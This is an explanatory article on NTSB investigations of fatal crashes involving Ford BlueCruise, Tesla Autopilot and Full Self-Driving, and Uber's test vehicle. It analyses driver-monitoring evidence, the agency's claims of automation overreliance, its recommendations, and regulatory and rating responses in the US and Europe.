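Investigators have to confirm that a driver did not react before they infer anything from the missing reaction. In both Ford crashes, separate modules each recorded that nobody had pressed the brake or the accelerator. The steering angle changed only by the small amounts that BlueCruise needed to keep the car in its lane. The modules also recorded that automatic emergency braking was on but had not requested braking.

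Tire marks on the road provide a check that does not depend on the car's electronics. In San Antonio, investigators found two short parallel tire marks in the center lane. Their characteristics fitted tires pressed hard into the road by the impact rather than the start of emergency braking. In Philadelphia, the Ford left no marks before the collision, while the Genesis left a long arc where its driver had swerved and lost control. Modern brakes often stop a car without leaving clear marks, so a lack of marks is weaker evidence that a driver did not brake than a pedal record showing no braking, though the two together are stronger than either alone.

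Physical evidence can also show whether anyone was driving. The NTSB found that someone was in the driver's seat of a Tesla Model S that hit a tree and burned in Spring, Texas, in April 2021, killing both occupants, although local police had said the seat was empty. Home security video showed the owner getting into the driver's seat at the start of the trip. The damaged event data recorder showed that both front seats were occupied with their belts buckled, and that someone had pressed the accelerator as far as 98.8% in the last few seconds before the crash.

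The Spring record established that a driver was present and acting, but not that he was paying attention. A more recent Texas crash shows why the two are different. On June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed through the front of a house in Katy and killed a woman inside. *Preliminary NTSB findings* (McClenagan, 2026) reports that the NTSB's preliminary report, released on July 15, supported the local investigators' conclusion that the driver had overridden the car's self-driving mode by pressing the accelerator all the way down. *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the mode was Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance system, and that NHTSA is also investigating.

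A fully pressed accelerator establishes who was controlling the car's speed, and it makes the Katy crash very different from the two Ford crashes, in which the drivers did nothing. But a pedal sensor measures only the position of the pedal. A driver might floor the accelerator deliberately, or might see the danger, aim for the brake and hit the wrong pedal, then press harder as the car speeds up. Someone having a seizure can stiffen a leg against the pedal. The sensor could record the same trace for the driver who mistook the pedals, who was paying attention, and the driver having a seizure, who was not.

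To choose between the three explanations, an investigator would look at what else happened in those seconds. Steering away from the house would suggest that the driver saw it. Repeated pedal presses, or a quick switch to the brake, would fit a driver trying to correct a mistake, while one long press with no steering would leave all three open. Cabin video would help more than any of this evidence.

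## How the findings shaped conclusions about driver monitoring

A torque log can establish a good deal about the car even when it doesn't settle whether the driver was paying attention. Nobody knows what the Williston driver was doing in his last six minutes, but Autopilot certainly steered through them without warning him. Most of the NTSB's recommendations about driver monitoring rest on findings like this about what a car let its driver do, which need less proof than findings about the driver's mind. The agency also said why the drivers had stopped watching, but its evidence for that is weaker.

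### From Williston to a call for standards

The NTSB found that the driver in the Williston crash never reacted to the truck and had gone for long periods without detectable hands on the wheel. From these two main facts, it concluded that Tesla's monitoring of the steering wheel "was not an effective method of ensuring driver engagement". In 2017 it recommended that makers of Level 2 cars find a better way to sense whether drivers are engaged and to alert those who are not (Safety Recommendation H-17-42).

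H-17-42 left the choice of method to the manufacturers. Cameras were an obvious candidate because Toyota already had an eye-tracking system in its Lexus cars, and Cadillac's Super Cruise tracked the driver's head with an infrared camera on the steering column. The NTSB also cited a United Nations regulation, due to take effect in early 2018, that would require lane-keeping systems to give a visual warning after 15 seconds of hands-off driving and switch off after a minute.

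Under that rule, the Williston driver would have had to touch the wheel at least once a minute to keep Autopilot on, or about 37 times on his last trip. But he could have done so without looking up, so a shorter timer would not have addressed the NTSB's main complaint, that steering-wheel torque is a poor surrogate for attention.

The Tempe vehicle had a camera on the test operator, but nothing acted on its images during the drive. The NTSB listed Uber's ineffective oversight of its operators and its lack of adequate mechanisms for dealing with complacency among the contributing causes. *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*, in Bus & Motorcoach News, quotes the board's view that Uber "did not adequately recognize the risk of automation complacency". An employer can do some of the monitoring by reviewing footage and disciplining people who look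 at their phones, but a private owner has no supervisor, so the car has to do all the monitoring during the drive.

The Mountain View crash exposed a different weakness in driver monitoring. The car detected torque on the steering wheel for almost two-thirds of the driver's last stretch on Autopilot and gave him no alert in the final 15 minutes, yet his phone's log showed a game running during the drive. The NTSB named Tesla's ineffective monitoring as a contributing cause and said it "facilitated the driver's complacency and inattentiveness".

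This time the NTSB asked NHTSA to work with SAE International on performance standards for driver monitoring systems, which were to minimize disengagement, prevent complacency and account for foreseeable misuse (Recommendation H-20-3). It also asked SAE to work with NHTSA on the standards (H-20-7), and asked NHTSA to require new Level 2 cars to meet them once they were finished (H-20-4). A performance standard would come with a test of whether a carmaker had complied, which a request to sense engagement "more effectively" does not provide.

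CollisionWeek reports that the Mountain View crash investigation produced nine new recommendations and repeated seven earlier ones. Some of the recommendations went to Apple and eight other makers of portable devices because the evidence involved a phone as well as a car.

### What the Ford crashes added

Ford's cars had a camera that tracked the driver's gaze, roughly what the NTSB had been asking other manufacturers for since 2017. Both drivers still hit stationary cars, so the 2026 recommendations are mostly about how a monitoring system uses its camera data.

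Recommendation H-26-4 is for NHTSA to require monitoring systems in all new Level 2 cars that, at a minimum, warn about short glances that add up over a prolonged period, distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object held in front of it, and time their alerts to keep eyes-off-road time low. H-26-5 is for Ford to make the same changes in its new vehicles, but neither recommendation covers Fords already on the road.

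The request about short glances comes from San Antonio, where the log shows directly that brief looks at the windshield reset the timer. The request about objects comes from the Philadelphia re-enactment. It does not depend on proof that the driver was reading her phone, because the NTSB needed to show only that the car would have allowed it.

Meeting the second request may take more than new software. The NTSB found that Ford's steering-column camera could not capture obstructions between the top of the steering wheel and the windshield. A camera near the rearview mirror would have a better view of a phone held there. Software could also try to recognize that posture from what the existing camera sees of the driver's hands and forearms, though it would presumably raise some false alarms.

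H-26-3 is a recommendation that NHTSA require event data recorders in new Level 2 cars to store whether the system was available and engaged, any rejected attempts to engage it, driver alerts, and faults in the monitoring and braking systems. When NHTSA amended the recorder rule in December 2024, it extended the required recording from 5 seconds to 20 and raised the rate from two readings a second to ten, but added no requirement for data about automation. In 2025 it dropped a plan to consider adding such data.

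The length of the recording would matter as much as what it contained. The Ford driver in San Antonio received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before impact, and the one in Philadelphia received an alert 26 seconds before. A recorder that stored only the last 20 seconds before impact would have kept one of these three alerts.

The minimum list in H-26-3 also leaves out gaze zones, cabin images and steering torque. If Ford had stored only what is on the list, investigators of the San Antonio crash would have known that the driver received alerts, but not that he spent four of his last five seconds looking at the center screen. The recommendation would bring every manufacturer up to a common minimum, but for gaze data that minimum is below what Ford already stored voluntarily.

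Another recommendation, H-26-2, would have cars notify their manufacturer of any crash that the manufacturer must report to NHTSA. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 Level 2 incidents, about 85% of the total, and Ford reported 35. Tesla learned of most of its crashes through telematics. The NTSB thought the gap between manufacturers was too large to be explained by differences in their systems alone, and concluded that NHTSA's database is probably missing many crashes.

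When the NTSB adopted the Ford report on March 31, 2026, it also closed several older recommendations. It closed H-20-3 and H-20-4 as "acceptable" because NHTSA had continued its research, although no US standard exists. It labeled a new recommendation, H-26-3, "unacceptable response" from the start because it replaced three from 2017 on which the government had not acted adequately.

| Recommendation | Recipient | Request | Status on March 31, 2026 |
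|---|---|---|---|
| H-17-42 (2017) | Six carmakers | A more effective way to sense engagement | Open: acceptable response from five, unacceptable from one |
| H-20-3 (2020) | NHTSA | Performance standards for driver monitoring, with SAE | Closed as acceptable, replaced by H-26-4 |
| H-20-4 (2020) | NHTSA | Compulsory monitoring that meets those standards | Closed as acceptable, replaced by H-26-4 |
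| H-20-7 (2020) | SAE International | Work with NHTSA on the standards | Closed as unacceptable, no response received |
| H-26-3 (2026) | NHTSA | Recording of alerts and automation status | Open, unacceptable response |
| H-26-4 (2026) | NHTSA | Monitoring that counts short glances and recognizes objects in the line of sight | Open, awaiting response |
| H-26-5 (2026) | Ford | The same changes in new Fords | New |

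On April 14, the NTSB (2026) sent letters asking the Department of Transportation, NHTSA and Ford to reply within 90 days, by July 13. The NTSB cannot compel any of them to act.

### From "distracted" to "overreliant"

All these recommendations would stand even if the NTSB had said only that the drivers were distracted and their cars allowed it. The NTSB (2026) went further, putting "automation overreliance" in the headline of its press release on the Ford crashes. In its probable cause findings, it attributed the San Antonio driver's distraction to overreliance on BlueCruise and cited both overreliance and misuse in the Philadelphia crash.

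The NTSB had several grounds for its conclusion about the San Antonio driver. In the stored gaze data, he never looked at the road for more than 0.4 seconds at a time, and he had received two alerts shortly before the crash. He also seemed to understand BlueCruise, since he had bought the car new, driven it more than 11,000 miles and shown knowledge of the system when he talked to Ford's staff. For the Philadelphia driver, the NTSB had only one earlier alert and the way she was probably holding her phone.

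The evidence that the drivers neglected the road is much stronger than the evidence of why they did. Anyone who looks at a map for four seconds out of five while BlueCruise steers is not monitoring the system properly, which meets the NTSB's definition of overreliance whatever the reason. For overreliance to explain the neglect and not just describe it, the word has to mean something like misplaced trust, where the driver looked away because he expected the car to cope. But a driver looking for a charging station at night might stare at the map even in a car that cannot steer itself, so the staring alone does not establish misplaced trust.

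The evidence about familiarity is especially awkward, because the NTSB has treated both knowledge and ignorance of a system as signs of overreliance, which makes either one weak evidence of it. At Williston, it paired overreliance with "a lack of understanding of system limitations". In San Antonio, it treated the driver's good understanding as evidence of overreliance. The Nation's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says* recounts that the Mountain View driver knew Autopilot went wrong where he later crashed and had told relatives so. The NTSB found that he was overreliant too.

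The agency wrote that it had no information about the Philadelphia driver's familiarity with BlueCruise. Later in the same report, it wrote that lack of familiarity was not a factor in either crash. Without that information, it is hard to see how the agency could rule out lack of familiarity in the Philadelphia crash.

The NTSB ruled out familiarity as a factor at Mountain View. CIEHF's *Understanding Misuse of Partially Automated Vehicles*, a critique of the Mountain View report by Britain's Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors, considers this a mistake and argues that familiarity can itself produce too much trust. Every trip that ended safely, even when the driver had to correct the steering, may have taught him that the system was good enough. On this account, a driver can know about a fault and still rely on the car too much.

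The institute also objected to the word "distraction" and preferred "inattention". It argued that a person can be distracted only from a task they are doing, and that a man playing a game while his car steers may not have been doing the driving task at all. The choice of word matters because "distraction" implies that the phone is the problem, while "inattention" allows for the possibility that the car had left him too little to do. But CIEHF had no direct evidence of what the driver believed either, and its claim that he trusted the system too much is an inference from the same crash.

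The NTSB's best evidence of overreliance comes from the Williston crash. The driver had used Autopilot on roads for which Tesla said it was not intended, and had his cruising speed set to 70 mph for almost 29 minutes before leaving one of them. His choice of road is evidence of how much he trusted the system, independent of his failure to see the truck. But the agency's conclusions do not fit together well. It found that it could not determine why he was inattentive, yet its statement of probable cause attributed his inattention to overreliance.

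None of these cases includes a comparison with the same driver's behavior during manual driving. If the San Antonio driver looked at his screen just as often when driving manually, BlueCruise was not the reason he did it. Ford's monitoring module could not provide that comparison because it stores data only while BlueCruise is on.

Simple geometry offers some support for the NTSB. Suppose that a driver is steering for himself at the San Antonio car's speed, that the car points one degree away from the direction of the lane, and that he looks away for 1.6 seconds, the longest look in the log:

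drift = 109.6 feet per second × 1.6 seconds × tan(1°) = 3.1 feet

A car 6 feet wide in the center of a 12-foot lane has 3 feet to spare on each side, so if it drifted, it would reach the lane line before the San Antonio driver looked up. People text while steering, but few could keep up his pattern of glances for long without wandering. He was very likely relying on the car to steer, which is what Ford sells BlueCruise to do. To show overreliance, the NTSB had to establish that he was also relying on the car to watch for stopped traffic, and his glances cannot show whether he was.

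### Field studies of drivers with and without automation

Studies of ordinary drivers compare driving with and without partial automation, which the crash investigations do not, though the results describe only groups of drivers. In two studies by Reagan and colleagues (2021 and 2025), both cited by the NTSB, drivers handled phones and in-car devices more with partial automation on than when driving manually. Gaspar and Carney (2019) and Morando and colleagues (2021) found that drivers' average and longest glances away from the road were both longer with automation on.

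The 2025 study by Reagan and colleagues also has a result more relevant to overreliance. Drivers were considerably more distracted by other activities with a later-generation system, which steered for longer without interruption, than with an earlier one from the same manufacturer. This is what we would expect if drivers became distracted because they trusted the more capable steering. If they looked at their phones for reasons unrelated to the automation, the quality of its steering should make little difference.

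Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024) surveyed owners of cars from three manufacturers. Owners said they were more likely to do other things while using partial automation, and that they thought this was safer than doing them while driving manually. The share who were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% for one manufacturer to 52% for another. These answers describe drivers' beliefs, which torque logs and gaze records cannot show, but they come from owners in general rather than from the people who crashed.

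A real effect on drivers in general still leaves the individual case open. Suppose, with invented numbers, that drivers use a phone for 10% of their time in manual driving and 15% with automation on. The share of phone use under automation that the automation accounts for is:

(15 − 10) / 15 = 33%

If everyone who would have used a phone in manual driving also uses it under automation, two-thirds of the phone use an investigator finds in automated cars would have happened anyway. Automation would have to more than double the rate of phone use to be the more likely explanation of a given driver's phone use. The NTSB does not say how large the increase was in the studies it cites, so those studies make overreliance plausible but not probable in San Antonio and Philadelphia.

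Cicchino (2024), at the IIHS, compared crash rates for Nissan and BMW cars that had partial automation with those for similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features. The study found no reduction in crashes from the automation, which suggests its overall effect is modest. Extra distraction might be cancelling out a safety benefit, or there might be little of either.

Some critics think that the NTSB blames drivers too much. The human-factors site Visual Expert called the Tempe conclusions "highly surprising", because the agency accepted that people become less vigilant when they monitor automation, yet named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause and Uber's failings only as contributing factors. This is a reasonable objection to how the NTSB ranked the causes, but research on vigilance explains the operator's conduct less well. It predicts that an operator's mind will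 drift during a dull drive, whereas this operator had put a phone in the console before the drive began.

### Tesla's and Ford's answers

Fortune (2019) reported that Tesla had not replied to H-17-42 by September 2019, two years after the NTSB issued it, and that the agency had rated the other carmakers' responses acceptable. In 2026 the NTSB listed five acceptable responses and one unacceptable one. It did not name the company with the unacceptable response, which was presumably Tesla.

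Tesla's public position was that the driver is responsible. In a note about its version 8 software, which CIEHF quotes, Tesla told owners that "you need to maintain control and responsibility of your vehicle". This correctly describes how Level 2 works, but it does not answer the NTSB's objection that Tesla had no good way of knowing whether drivers were doing so. CIEHF concluded from the same division of labor between driver and car that if a Level 2 car cannot confirm that its driver is watching the road, half of the system is missing and the car should not operate.

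In 2021 Tesla began using a camera above the rearview mirror to detect inattentive drivers while Autopilot was on. This met much of recommendation H-17-42, but early Model S and Model X cars have no cabin camera, so a software update cannot add camera-based monitoring to them.

Ford was more conciliatory. In a statement carried by CarPro's *NTSB Cites Driver Inattention in BlueCruise Fatal Crashes*, it promised to take the recommendations "under serious consideration", which does not commit it to any specific action. It also called alcohol "a key factor in these incidents". That is fair for the Philadelphia crash, but in San Antonio the drunk driver was in the stationary Honda. The NTSB put his blood alcohol above 0.3 grams per deciliter. His drinking might explain why the Honda had stopped in the center lane, but not why the sober Ford driver was looking at a screen. AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford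 BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations* reports a narrower claim from Ford's statement to Reuters, that one of the drivers was impaired.

Ford's system was not designed to detect impairment, which leaves a gap in monitoring for alcohol. The NTSB repeated an earlier recommendation, H-22-22, that NHTSA require new cars to detect a drunk driver and prevent or limit driving. Congress had ordered a rule on such technology by November 2024, but NHTSA missed that date. Its published plan was to finish analyzing public comments by November 2026, with no date for a rule.

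The NTSB approved of Ford's decision to restrict hands-free driving to mapped highways and to monitor drivers with a camera. Both measures addressed recommendations the board had made to other companies. The two cars that crashed had the original version of BlueCruise, but according to CBT News' *NTSB faults Ford BlueCruise*, the board concluded that the crashes would have happened with an updated version too.

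### What regulators and testers have done

The largest regulatory step in the United States so far is Tesla's December 2023 recall of about 2 million cars, which used a software update to add more prominent alerts and further driver checks to Autopilot. The direct cause was NHTSA's defect investigation, although CBT News credits the recall to investigations by the NTSB, which has no power over recalls. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a follow-up inquiry into whether the update was enough, citing crashes in updated cars and its own preliminary tests. It was also concerned that part of the remedy required owners to opt in and that drivers could easily reverse it.

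In January 2025, NHTSA upgraded its BlueCruise investigation to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage. When the NTSB held its hearing, NHTSA had three BlueCruise investigations pending and said it would review the recommendations. In September 2026, it also opened an inquiry into openpilot, driver-assistance software from Comma AI that owners add to cars they already have. H-26-4 covers only the systems in new vehicles, so it would not apply to products like this.

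Progress toward a US standard has been slow. NHTSA told the NTSB in July 2025 that SAE had shown no interest in helping, but that NHTSA had enough expertise to write performance standards alone. The agency presented some early research results that November.

The European Union has moved faster, requiring distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new vehicles from July 2026. These systems must monitor the driver's gaze in manual driving as well as in partial automation. If manufacturers stored the warnings from both, investigators would have a basis for the comparison that was missing in San Antonio. The EU has also required event data recorders in all new passenger cars since July 2024. The NTSB describes them as storing the status of every safety system for the 30 seconds before an event, which is long enough to have covered all three Ford alerts.

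Euro NCAP's voluntary ratings call for stricter monitoring than Ford's system provided. To earn a top rating, a car must alert a driver who has looked away for three seconds. Short glances away are limited to a total of ten seconds in thirty, and only a two-second look at the road may reset the count.

How much these rules would have helped in San Antonio is uncertain. A three-second limit would probably have moved the last alert from 8 seconds before impact to 10. The count of short glances depends on how long the driver looked up after that alert, which nobody knows. If he watched the road for two seconds, the count started again and had reached only four seconds when he hit the Honda. Suppose instead that he kept looking away until the last telematics record, six seconds before impact, and then glanced up briefly. Starting with the five-second look that set off the alert, the total would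 be:

5 + 2 + 1.4 + 1.6 = 10 seconds

The driver would have reached the limit 1.6 seconds before impact, too late for most drivers to respond and avoid the car. The warning could have come several seconds sooner if his look away from the road before the first alert also counted, but only if he had not watched the road for two straight seconds in between. Counting short glances would identify drivers like him much more reliably than Ford's timer did, but it might not have prevented his crash.

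Euro NCAP also tests whether the car detects a phone held against the steering wheel between 9 and 11 o'clock or between 1 and 3 o'clock. The Philadelphia driver seems to have held hers at the top of the wheel, near 12, so a car could pass this test and still fail to detect phone use like hers.

In the United States, the IIHS began rating partial-automation safeguards in 2024. Its tests cover the accuracy of eye and head tracking, whether the car detects a driver holding a phone-sized object, and whether it mistakes a weight hung on the wheel for a hand. Consumer Reports began its own ratings in 2023. The two organizations disagree about some cars, but both rated BlueCruise favorably against its competitors, so a good rating has so far shown how a system compares with others rather than whether it is good enough.

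The NTSB acknowledged that better monitoring is only one way to keep drivers engaged. In the month-long study by Mueller and colleagues, drivers received a first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average, which suggests that warnings alone do not hold people's attention for long. In H-26-1, the agency asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines on designing the automation itself to promote engagement.

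One such design shares the steering between the driver and the car. Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024) describe systems that yield to light pressure from the driver, so they hold the lane less precisely. The driver can feel the car's imperfect steering and stays more involved. Manufacturers may be reluctant to sell steering that feels worse than a competitor's. The method also works only when drivers have their hands on the wheel, so it could not have helped in either Ford while the car was in hands-free mode.
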